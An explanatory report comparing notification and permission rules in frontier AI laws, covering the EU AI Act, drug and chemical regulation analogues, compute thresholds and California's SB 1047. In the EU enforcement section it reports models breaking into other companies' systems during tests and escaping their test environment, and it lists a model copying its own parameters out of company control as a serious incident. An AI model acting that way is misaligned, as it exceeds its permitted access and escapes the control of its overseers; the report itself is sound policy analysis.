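# Notification rather than permission in enacted frontier AI laws

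## What it means to notify a government or ask its permission

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for models that learn from broad data, adapt to a wide range of tasks, and could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier models. These laws require developers to notify authorities, publish documents, report incidents or undergo audits. None of the four is known to require a government's consent to train a model.

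In most cases, the developer decides whether a frontier model may be built. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, reported that any firm in the United States could then legally train a model of any size, at any time and at whatever level of risk it chose to accept. The only federal measures were reporting requirements in an executive order, and no model had yet crossed their threshold. Lawmakers have since added duties to tell someone about a model. A duty to tell is easy to mistake for a duty to wait for an answer, but only the second takes the final decision away from the developer.

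### The stages at which a law can act

A frontier model passes through five stages. In planning, the developer chooses the model's size, gathers data and reserves computers. In training, those computers run for weeks or months and adjust the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. During internal use, the developer's staff use the model for work such as writing software or doing research. At release, the developer gives outsiders access through an app, a paid connection to its servers, or a file that anyone can download. After release, the developer can still monitor the model, change its safeguards or withdraw it.

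Legal terms do not match these stages neatly. In EU law, "placing on the market" means first making a model available in the Union, while the American state laws use "deployment" for making a model available outside the company. Both terms concern release, so they do not cover a company that finishes training a model and keeps it for its own staff, which may last months or be permanent. A rule that applies only at release therefore lets the developer decide whether to train the model and whether to use it internally. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the firm, first in its list of obstacles to an approval system, and Anderljung and colleagues argued that effective governance needs intervention during development, at deployment and afterward.

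### Four kinds of power

A law can give an authority more or less say at any of these stages. The simplest way to tell how much is to consider what happens if the developer submits its documents and the authority never replies.

| Rule | What the developer must do | If the authority never replies | Going ahead without a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority something | The developer carries on | Lawful |
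| Notice with a waiting period | Tell the authority, then wait a fixed time | The developer may start once the time has run out | Unlawful during the wait, lawful after it |
| Permission | Apply, then wait for approval | The developer may not start | Unlawful |

Writers also use "licensing", "approval" and "preclearance" for permission. A notification rule can carry a heavy fine and still not require permission, because the company is fined only for failing to send the notice and complies by sending it. Under a permission rule, a company breaks the law if it builds the model without approval, even if it has filed all the paperwork.

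Suspension power is an authority's power to halt or restrict a model after training or release has begun. It can accompany any of the rules in the table, but it matters most with plain notification, because a notice alone doesn't let the authority intervene. An authority with suspension power still has to act to stop a project, and it may have to defend its decision in court while the project continues.

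The rules also determine who bears the consequences when an authority is slow or understaffed. Under notification, or once a waiting period has run out, the project goes ahead unexamined and the public bears any risk. If permission is required, the project is on hold until the authority decides, and the developer bears the delay. Two American regimes, both older than any AI law, illustrate this.

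### A 30-day wait: trials of new drugs

In the United States, whoever wants to test a new drug on people (the "sponsor") must first send an investigational new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the sponsor must then wait 30 calendar days before starting any trial, during which the agency can check that the trial would not expose its subjects to unreasonable risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an application goes into effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA notifies the sponsor of a "clinical hold", or earlier if FDA tells the sponsor the study may begin.

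The text in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2025) bars investigators from giving the drug to human subjects until the application is in effect. A dose on day 10 is therefore unlawful unless FDA has cleared the study early. By day 31, dosing is lawful under this rule even if no official has responded, because the sponsor does not need anyone to grant the application.

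Besides the waiting period, FDA has the power to impose a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* describes as an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. When FDA consulted on these procedures, one commenter suggested delaying any hold until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal, except where the safety or rights of subjects were at stake. FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the procedures had to suit a process that "gives reviewers little time" to decide. An authority can more easily accept a short waiting period if it can also stop the work later.

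The same rules also require permission in some cases. A trial that relies on an exception from informed consent may not proceed without FDA's prior written authorization, under the rule reproduced by CustomsMobile (2025), so it cannot go ahead merely because FDA has not objected. A company also needs FDA's approval to market a drug, which means the same drug can face a waiting period before its first human test and a permission requirement before sale. A law on AI could likewise treat training and release differently. Calling a whole regime "licensing" or "notification" without naming the stage is therefore not very informative.

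### From silence to a finding: new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 governs new industrial chemicals in the United States, and Congress later changed it from requiring notification to requiring permission. The older text, in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), required a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. EPA could extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause. It did not have to reach any conclusion, and if it did nothing, production could begin once the period ended.

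EPA had to do considerable work to stop a chemical. If it had too little information and thought the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, it could propose an order to prohibit or limit production, but only at least 45 days before the period ended. The manufacturer then had 30 days to file objections. If the objections met the statute's requirements, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal district court for an injunction unless the objections changed its mind. For certain chemicals, EPA had to publish its reasons if it took no action, but the manufacturer did not have to wait for them.

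Since the Lautenberg Act amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016, EPA's silence no longer allows a manufacturer to start production. The U.S. Code still requires the manufacturer to send a notice 90 days ahead, but EPA must now also review it, make a determination about risk and take whatever action that determination requires. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings. If EPA finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", production may start at once, even if part of the 90 days remains. The other four findings cover chemicals that present an unreasonable risk, that may present one, that EPA has too little information to evaluate, or that will involve substantial quantities and exposure. Each of these four requires EPA to impose restrictions, which may go as far as a ban. If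 EPA misses its deadline, it must ordinarily refund the manufacturer's fees, but it must still make a determination, and nobody may make the chemical until it does.

The amendments changed the law from notice with a waiting period to permission, because EPA's silence no longer allows a manufacturer to proceed. The manufacturer's document is still called a "notice", and the review period is still 90 days. Before the amendments, EPA made formal safety determinations on about 20% of new-chemical submissions, and it must now make them on all submissions (EPA, 2024).

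Requiring EPA to decide on each notice caused substantial problems, although many people had expected the change to have little practical effect, according to Kevin McLean's *Three Years After—Where Does Implementation of the Lautenberg Act Stand?*. An agency that must reach a documented conclusion in limited time, which a court may review, needs a more rigorous process than one that can let the review period expire without deciding. In mid-2026, EPA had only slightly reduced its backlog of pending notices, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

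People close to the system disagree about the cause. *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a March 2026 hearing at which Richard Engler, speaking for an industry coalition, blamed ambiguous wording. He said phrases such as "may present unreasonable risk" had led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, including some low-risk biodegradable ones. Michal Freedhoff, who had run EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, pointed to a lack of resources, saying that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year. Both explanations could be true, and either would matter to a future licensing authority for AI. The rule itself looks secure for now. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might renew EPA's power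 to collect fees but was unlikely to change anything else of substance.

Even this permission rule does not cover everyone who makes a new chemical. EPA exempts small quantities made only for research and development, and it offers a shorter review for many chemicals produced at no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. Examining every new substance in every laboratory would take up most of an authority's time, so the law needs a measurable way to identify the cases worth examining. For AI models, legislators have mostly used the amount of computation as that measure.

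### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. For the language models at issue here, engineers usually estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The computer performs about two operations to process the token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change in response.

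Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is slightly above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model belongs in its most regulated class, and well below 10^26, the other common threshold. On 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would last about 35 days.

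The developer can do that calculation at the planning stage, because it picks the number of parameters and the amount of data, and has to reserve the chips before it can start. But nobody can test whether a model helps with the design of a weapon until the model exists, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Many of the precautions they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous, so they based their definition on models that *could* be. They suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify such models.

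They offered the compute threshold as a starting point. Better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation, and they wanted the scope of regulation to change over time to reflect this. Critics go further and doubt that compute tracks risk well enough to be the basis for legal duties. But a rule that applies before training must rely on something the developer already knows by then, and few other measurements of the model itself meet that condition.

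### Four questions to put to a law

A law's title and its term for the developer's paperwork are poor guides to what the law does, and four questions are more useful.

1. What triggers the duty, and when? A trigger can be a plan to use a certain amount of compute, the moment when a training run passes that amount, the first internal use, or release. Two laws with the same compute threshold can apply months apart.

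2. Whom must the developer tell? It may be a regulator or the public. A law can also require a company to write a safety document and merely keep it on file, in which case the authority may learn nothing until it asks.

3. Can anyone refuse? If an authority can, its silence has to be checked as well: whether the developer may proceed after a fixed time, as a drug sponsor may, or must wait for a decision, as a chemical manufacturer must.

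4. What can anyone do later? The answer may be a fine, an order to change the model, or suspension, and how much these achieve depends on what has already left the company. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and retrieved what remained, 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died by then, as *Certified Safe* recounts. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within minutes. Once it has published the model as a downloadable file, an order to withdraw it will not reach the copies that other people have already made.

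## The EU AI Act: a duty to notify within two weeks

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, according to their purpose. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, regardless of what anyone later builds with them. The Act calls the developers of these models "providers". They answer to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and in practice to its AI Office. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

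### Which models the notice covers

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

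Nobody can test a model against that standard before the model exists, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. In March 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies were developing them. The Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, but had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text.

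### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Because of the second condition, the duty can begin months before the model meets the threshold.

The Act's preamble explains why. Its numbered paragraphs, called recitals, impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate which models are coming to market and lets providers start talking to the office. The recital treats this as especially important for models that a provider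 plans to release as open source, since compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

The European Commission has since moved the expected notification date earlier. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate their compute before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the 10^25 threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is lower, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute, and notify if the total later passes the threshold or is expected to.

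Suppose a provider finishes its estimate on 1 March and finds that the planned model will pass the threshold. It must notify the Commission without delay and by 15 March at the latest, but it may begin training on 2 March, before it has sent the notification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply and does not require the provider to wait for a reply, so the training remains lawful even if the Commission never answers. The two weeks are a deadline for the provider's notification, unlike the 30 days that an American drug sponsor has to wait before a trial.

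The notice can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. The provider doesn't have to attach a safety plan or say what the model will be able to do, unless it wants to contest the classification. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission may then classify the model on its own initiative.

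### Estimating compute before a run

Applying a threshold to planned training requires a rule about which compute to count. The usual formula covers the main training run, but developers also use compute for preparing data and for later training. The European Commission's rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| The provider counts | The provider may leave out |
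|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating artificial training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples it throws away | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models whose parameters it merges into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
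| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

A provider must count the compute used to generate samples it later discards. If it generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. However, it does not have to count the compute used to train a parent model. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model can inherit much of the large one's ability.

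Providers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up at 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold but within the allowed margin of error. This is one reason a provider must keep monitoring even after a low estimate.

The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the interpretation of the Act set out in the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

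### What the Commission can accept or reject

With its notice, a provider may submit arguments that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects those arguments. Its decision determines only how the model is classified, and therefore whether the heavier duties apply. The provider can continue training in either case.

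The provider carries the burden of proof. The European Commission wants evidence of the model's current or expected capabilities, such as actual or forecast results on standard tests, and strongly advises including details of the model's design and data. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its response. The heavier duties apply in the meantime, so objecting does not postpone them. If the Commission accepts the arguments but the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

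In the Commission's view, safeguards do not help a provider at this stage, because a model with planned or existing safeguards still poses systemic risk, which the provider must go on assessing and reducing. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues instead that the classification requires both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as the Act defines it. Otherwise, a model with near-perfect safeguards would be included merely for being advanced. The Commission's reading seems safer for a notice that arrives before training, when the safeguards are only planned and nobody has tested the model. The paper's reading better fits the wording of Article 52, which lets a provider argue about risk as well as capability.

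The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold without receiving a notice. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria include the model's tested capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. A provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation and must give new reasons. Designation adds duties but does not stop the provider from training or selling the model.

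### The exclusion of research before release

Article 2(8) seems at first to contradict this. As the European Commission quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their placing on the market, and training is a development activity. The Act's definitions, printed alongside the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, raise the same difficulty. A provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, and the definition of such a model excludes models used for research before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

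The European Commission answers that Article 2(8) states a general rule, but that certain duties apply during the development of models that a provider intends to market. It lists the notice under Article 52, the documentation of training and testing, and the assessment of systemic risk, which under Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development. A strong argument for this view is that most cases in which it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold arise before release, so the duty to notify would otherwise have almost no effect. But the argument depends on the provider intending to market the model. A company that trains a very large model purely for research, and never releases it or puts it to use, has a good case that it does not have to give notice.

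Internal use is harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a model comes within the Act once its developer builds it into an AI system for internal use. By the same argument, a model that is not part of such a system stays outside the Act until release.

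The Act also may not cover a developer's internal use of a model outside the Union. It defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use in the Union, and most of the largest developers are American. If a laboratory in California used a new model to write its own software for months, whether the Act applied would depend on how closely that work was tied to a product sold in Europe.

### Duties under Article 55 and the Code of Practice

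Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's view is that providers must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run, and do so more thoroughly before key decisions. Serious incidents include major cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control.

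Article 55 leaves open what counts as an adequate test or an acceptable risk. Independent experts filled in much of this detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the European Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

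Under the chapter on safety and security, companies write two main documents. One is a framework that describes how the company assesses systemic risks, what level of risk it accepts and who is responsible. The company must finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office a copy within five business days. The other is a Model Report, which describes the particular model and the tests, explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and includes the results of any outside evaluation.

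A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim report first. So the AI Office can receive the full report after customers have begun to use the model, and the Code gives it no period in which to object.

Signatories to the Code undertake to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable, against criteria they wrote. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives the example of Anthropic, which chose to restrict its Claude Mythos model to selected partners, citing the risk that criminals would use its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The article describes this as the kind of staged access that the European guidance recommends.

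### Powers to evaluate, restrict and fine

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check a company's judgment and override it. It normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. The AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code, through an online connection or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

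*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a power to evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly say so. The European Commission's guidelines partly support the description, because they refer to evaluations throughout a lifecycle that begins with pre-training. But Article 92 does not require providers to have their models evaluated before training or releasing them, and the Commission chooses which models to examine.

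Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must give the company a chance to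 be heard before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Does the power to close a market amount to permission?

Some features of the system make it close to a requirement for permission to release. The AI Office may know about a model months ahead and will usually have the company's framework before launch. If it objects, it can threaten exclusion from a market of about 450 million people, and few companies would launch a model after a clear warning that it would be recalled. The European Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, partly to ensure "timely market placement", which suggests it expects to settle problems before they can delay a launch. A company that depends on European customers may well wait for a sign that the AI Office is satisfied, though the law doesn't require one.

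A provider still does not need a license to sell its model. It can release the model on the day it files the Model Report, without waiting for the AI Office to respond, so people may already be using it by the time officials have gathered enough evidence to act.

The power also applies only to the European market. A restriction there does not prevent a company from training the model, using it in its American offices or selling it elsewhere, and a recall cannot retrieve a file that people have already downloaded. Article 93 is therefore best understood as a power to suspend a model's release. It can act as a veto against a company that needs European sales and runs the model on its own servers, if the Commission uses it in time.

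### How legislators arrived at notification

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It focused on AI systems with risky uses and would have required their makers to check them against legal requirements before sale. The Council, which represents national governments, added provisions on general-purpose systems in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

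The European Parliament went further in its position of 14 June 2023, which added an article on "foundation models", roughly the models that the final Act calls general-purpose. Before putting such a model on the market, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to test the model with the help of independent experts, document it and register it in an EU database. These duties had no compute threshold, so they covered small models too. Registration would have required the provider to file information but not to get an official's approval.

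During the final negotiations in autumn 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, explored a tiered approach with stricter rules for the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that November. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications and that the law should regulate those rather than the underlying technology. For foundation models, they proposed mandatory codes of conduct for all developers. Each developer would publish a "model card" describing its model's capabilities and limits, and there would be no penalties at first. The governments also wanted to protect Europe's chances in the industry, where France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both young companies, were trying to catch up with American rivals.

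Opponents replied that voluntary rules for models would shift the burden to the smaller companies that build on those models, which would be liable for faults they could neither inspect nor repair. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties and fines, and put the heaviest duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. It also formally recognised codes of practice as a way to show compliance, which partly met the three governments' preference.

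Authorization before training does not appear in the Commission's proposal, the Council's position or Parliament's text. The institutions argued over whether developers should have any binding duties, and the strongest position tied those duties to release. Someone may have raised prior approval in private, but no institution adopted it as its position, so the final Act cannot be called a retreat from it.

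### Enforcement to the end of 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission expected providers that were already training or planning a model with systemic risk on that date to notify it within two weeks. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have published a count of the notices it has received. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list seems to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many providers notified, or whether they did so before, during or after training.

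Enforcement began during a run of security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Commission officials said both companies had told them before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relayed the news from Reuters. The AI Office gained 38 staff and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

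The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, called the Office's earlier approach "very cooperative" and read the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

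The Commission's public statements became tougher in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what providers told it.

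In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement. Some lawyers doubted that the Act covered models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. In *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Punto Informatico predicted that this broad reading would lead to legal disputes.

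The official's statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, under which providers must assess and reduce risks from the start of pre-training. If the Commission waits until a model has escaped, it will enforce those duties only after the precautions have failed. It may be choosing the cases it is most likely to win in court. Either way, it has given companies little reason to expect intervention in an ordinary training run.

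Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also put the responsibility for release on the companies, whereas a licensing authority would have had to make that decision itself. Asked about developers who warn of the dangers of AI, she said a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

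According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November. A request for information does not imply that a company has broken the law, and no fine, restriction or recall of a general-purpose model under the Act is known to have followed.

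## California's SB 1047: duties before training, and the veto

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers to have safeguards and a written safety plan in place before they began training a model. The EU's rule, by contrast, allows a developer to begin training before it sends its notice, which can be little more than an estimate of compute.

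State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone, so a claim made during the debate could be true of only some versions.

### The bill as introduced

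The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models with similar performance or general capability. A model that reached the same abilities with less compute would therefore still have been covered.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

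- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that made the determination had to certify it to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, and explain its reasons. It was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. One acceptable reason was that the new model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a positive determination.

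Under the first version, a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and give the state office a copy. It also had to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The developer would have decided for itself whether this clause applied, and the Attorney General could have sued if the developer judged the risk wrongly.

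The new office, the Frontier Model Division within California's Department of Technology, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries and anonymized incident reports, charged fees, and advised the Attorney General about violations. The bill gave it no procedure for approving or rejecting a model. Its influence would have come mainly from its guidance, because a developer without a positive determination would have had to implement that guidance and write a protocol that met the Division's criteria. The Division could therefore have made training harder for all such developers without ruling on any particular model.

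### The text that reached the governor

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered fewer models. It applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

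Before it began to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- put in place reasonable cybersecurity against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under its control
- implement a written safety and security protocol that set out its precautions, its tests for unreasonable risk and the conditions under which it would shut the model down
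- make senior staff responsible for seeing that the company followed the protocol
- publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets, and send the same copy to the Attorney General, who could demand the full text
- take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk

The bill no longer included the clause about refraining from training. Its outright prohibition applied once the model existed. The developer had to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm", a category close to the February list, before making it available to others or using it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

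That prohibition would have applied to a company that used a new model on its own software and never sold it. The February version had restricted only "commercial, public, or widespread use", so the final text was stricter about internal use, though looser about training.

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Final text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar capability | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, plus some large fine-tuned models |
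| Document for the state before training | Certification of safety, or the safety protocol | Redacted safety protocol |
| Explicit bar on starting a run | Yes, at unreasonable risk, unless the developer had certified the model as safe | No |
| Bar on purely internal use | Only if the use was "widespread" | Yes, at unreasonable risk |
| Bar on release | Yes, at unreasonable risk, with the same exception | Yes, at unreasonable risk |
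| Outside auditors | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| State approval of a run | None | None |

The auditors would have checked each developer's compliance, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report. The Attorney General would have received those reports, an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and notice of any safety incident within 72 hours. The first statement would have been due up to 30 days after the model's first use or release, so it could not have served as a check before that first use or release.

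The Board of Frontier Models replaced the Division as the bill's specialist body. Its nine members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and people from the AI industry and the open-source community. They would have voted on the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance on compute thresholds, audit rules and preventing unreasonable risk. The bill gave them no role in judging individual models.

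### Could anyone have refused a training run?

Wiener and the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee both denied that SB 1047 was a licensing bill. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, wrote that it did not require "licensing or permission to train or deploy any models". He added that he had refused calls to make developers get a state license before releasing a frontier model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, concluded that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime".

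SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies before training but would not have required them to get the state's permission to start. Suppose the bill had become law and a company planned to start a training run on 1 March. The company puts its safeguards in place, publishes its protocol on 28 February and sends the Attorney General a copy. It may start the next day, even if the Attorney General writes back that the protocol is inadequate, because the letter has no legal force. To stop the run, the Attorney General must sue and persuade a judge that the company has broken the law.

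How hard it would have been to stop a training run in court depends on the version of the bill. Under the February version, a court could issue an injunction only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Wiener relied on this limit when he told developers that the Attorney General could prevent a company from developing a model only in the rarest circumstances. The final text attached a similar condition to the largest fines but not to injunctions. As worded, it would have let a judge halt a run at a company that had ignored the cybersecurity duty, even if nobody was in immediate danger. The court would have held this power, and the state would have had to make its case before a run could be suspended.

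Nobody else named in the bill had a veto either. An auditor could record violations but not stop work. The Government Operations Agency could change which models the bill covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to ask whether a customer meant to train a covered model and had to be able to shut down the machines, but they did not need the state's approval before accepting the customer.

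SB 1047 would have set legal conditions for training, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether it met them. A law can likewise require a restaurant to have a working fire exit before it opens, without making the owner wait for an inspector's certificate. A developer that began training without a safety protocol would have broken California law even though no official had refused it permission.

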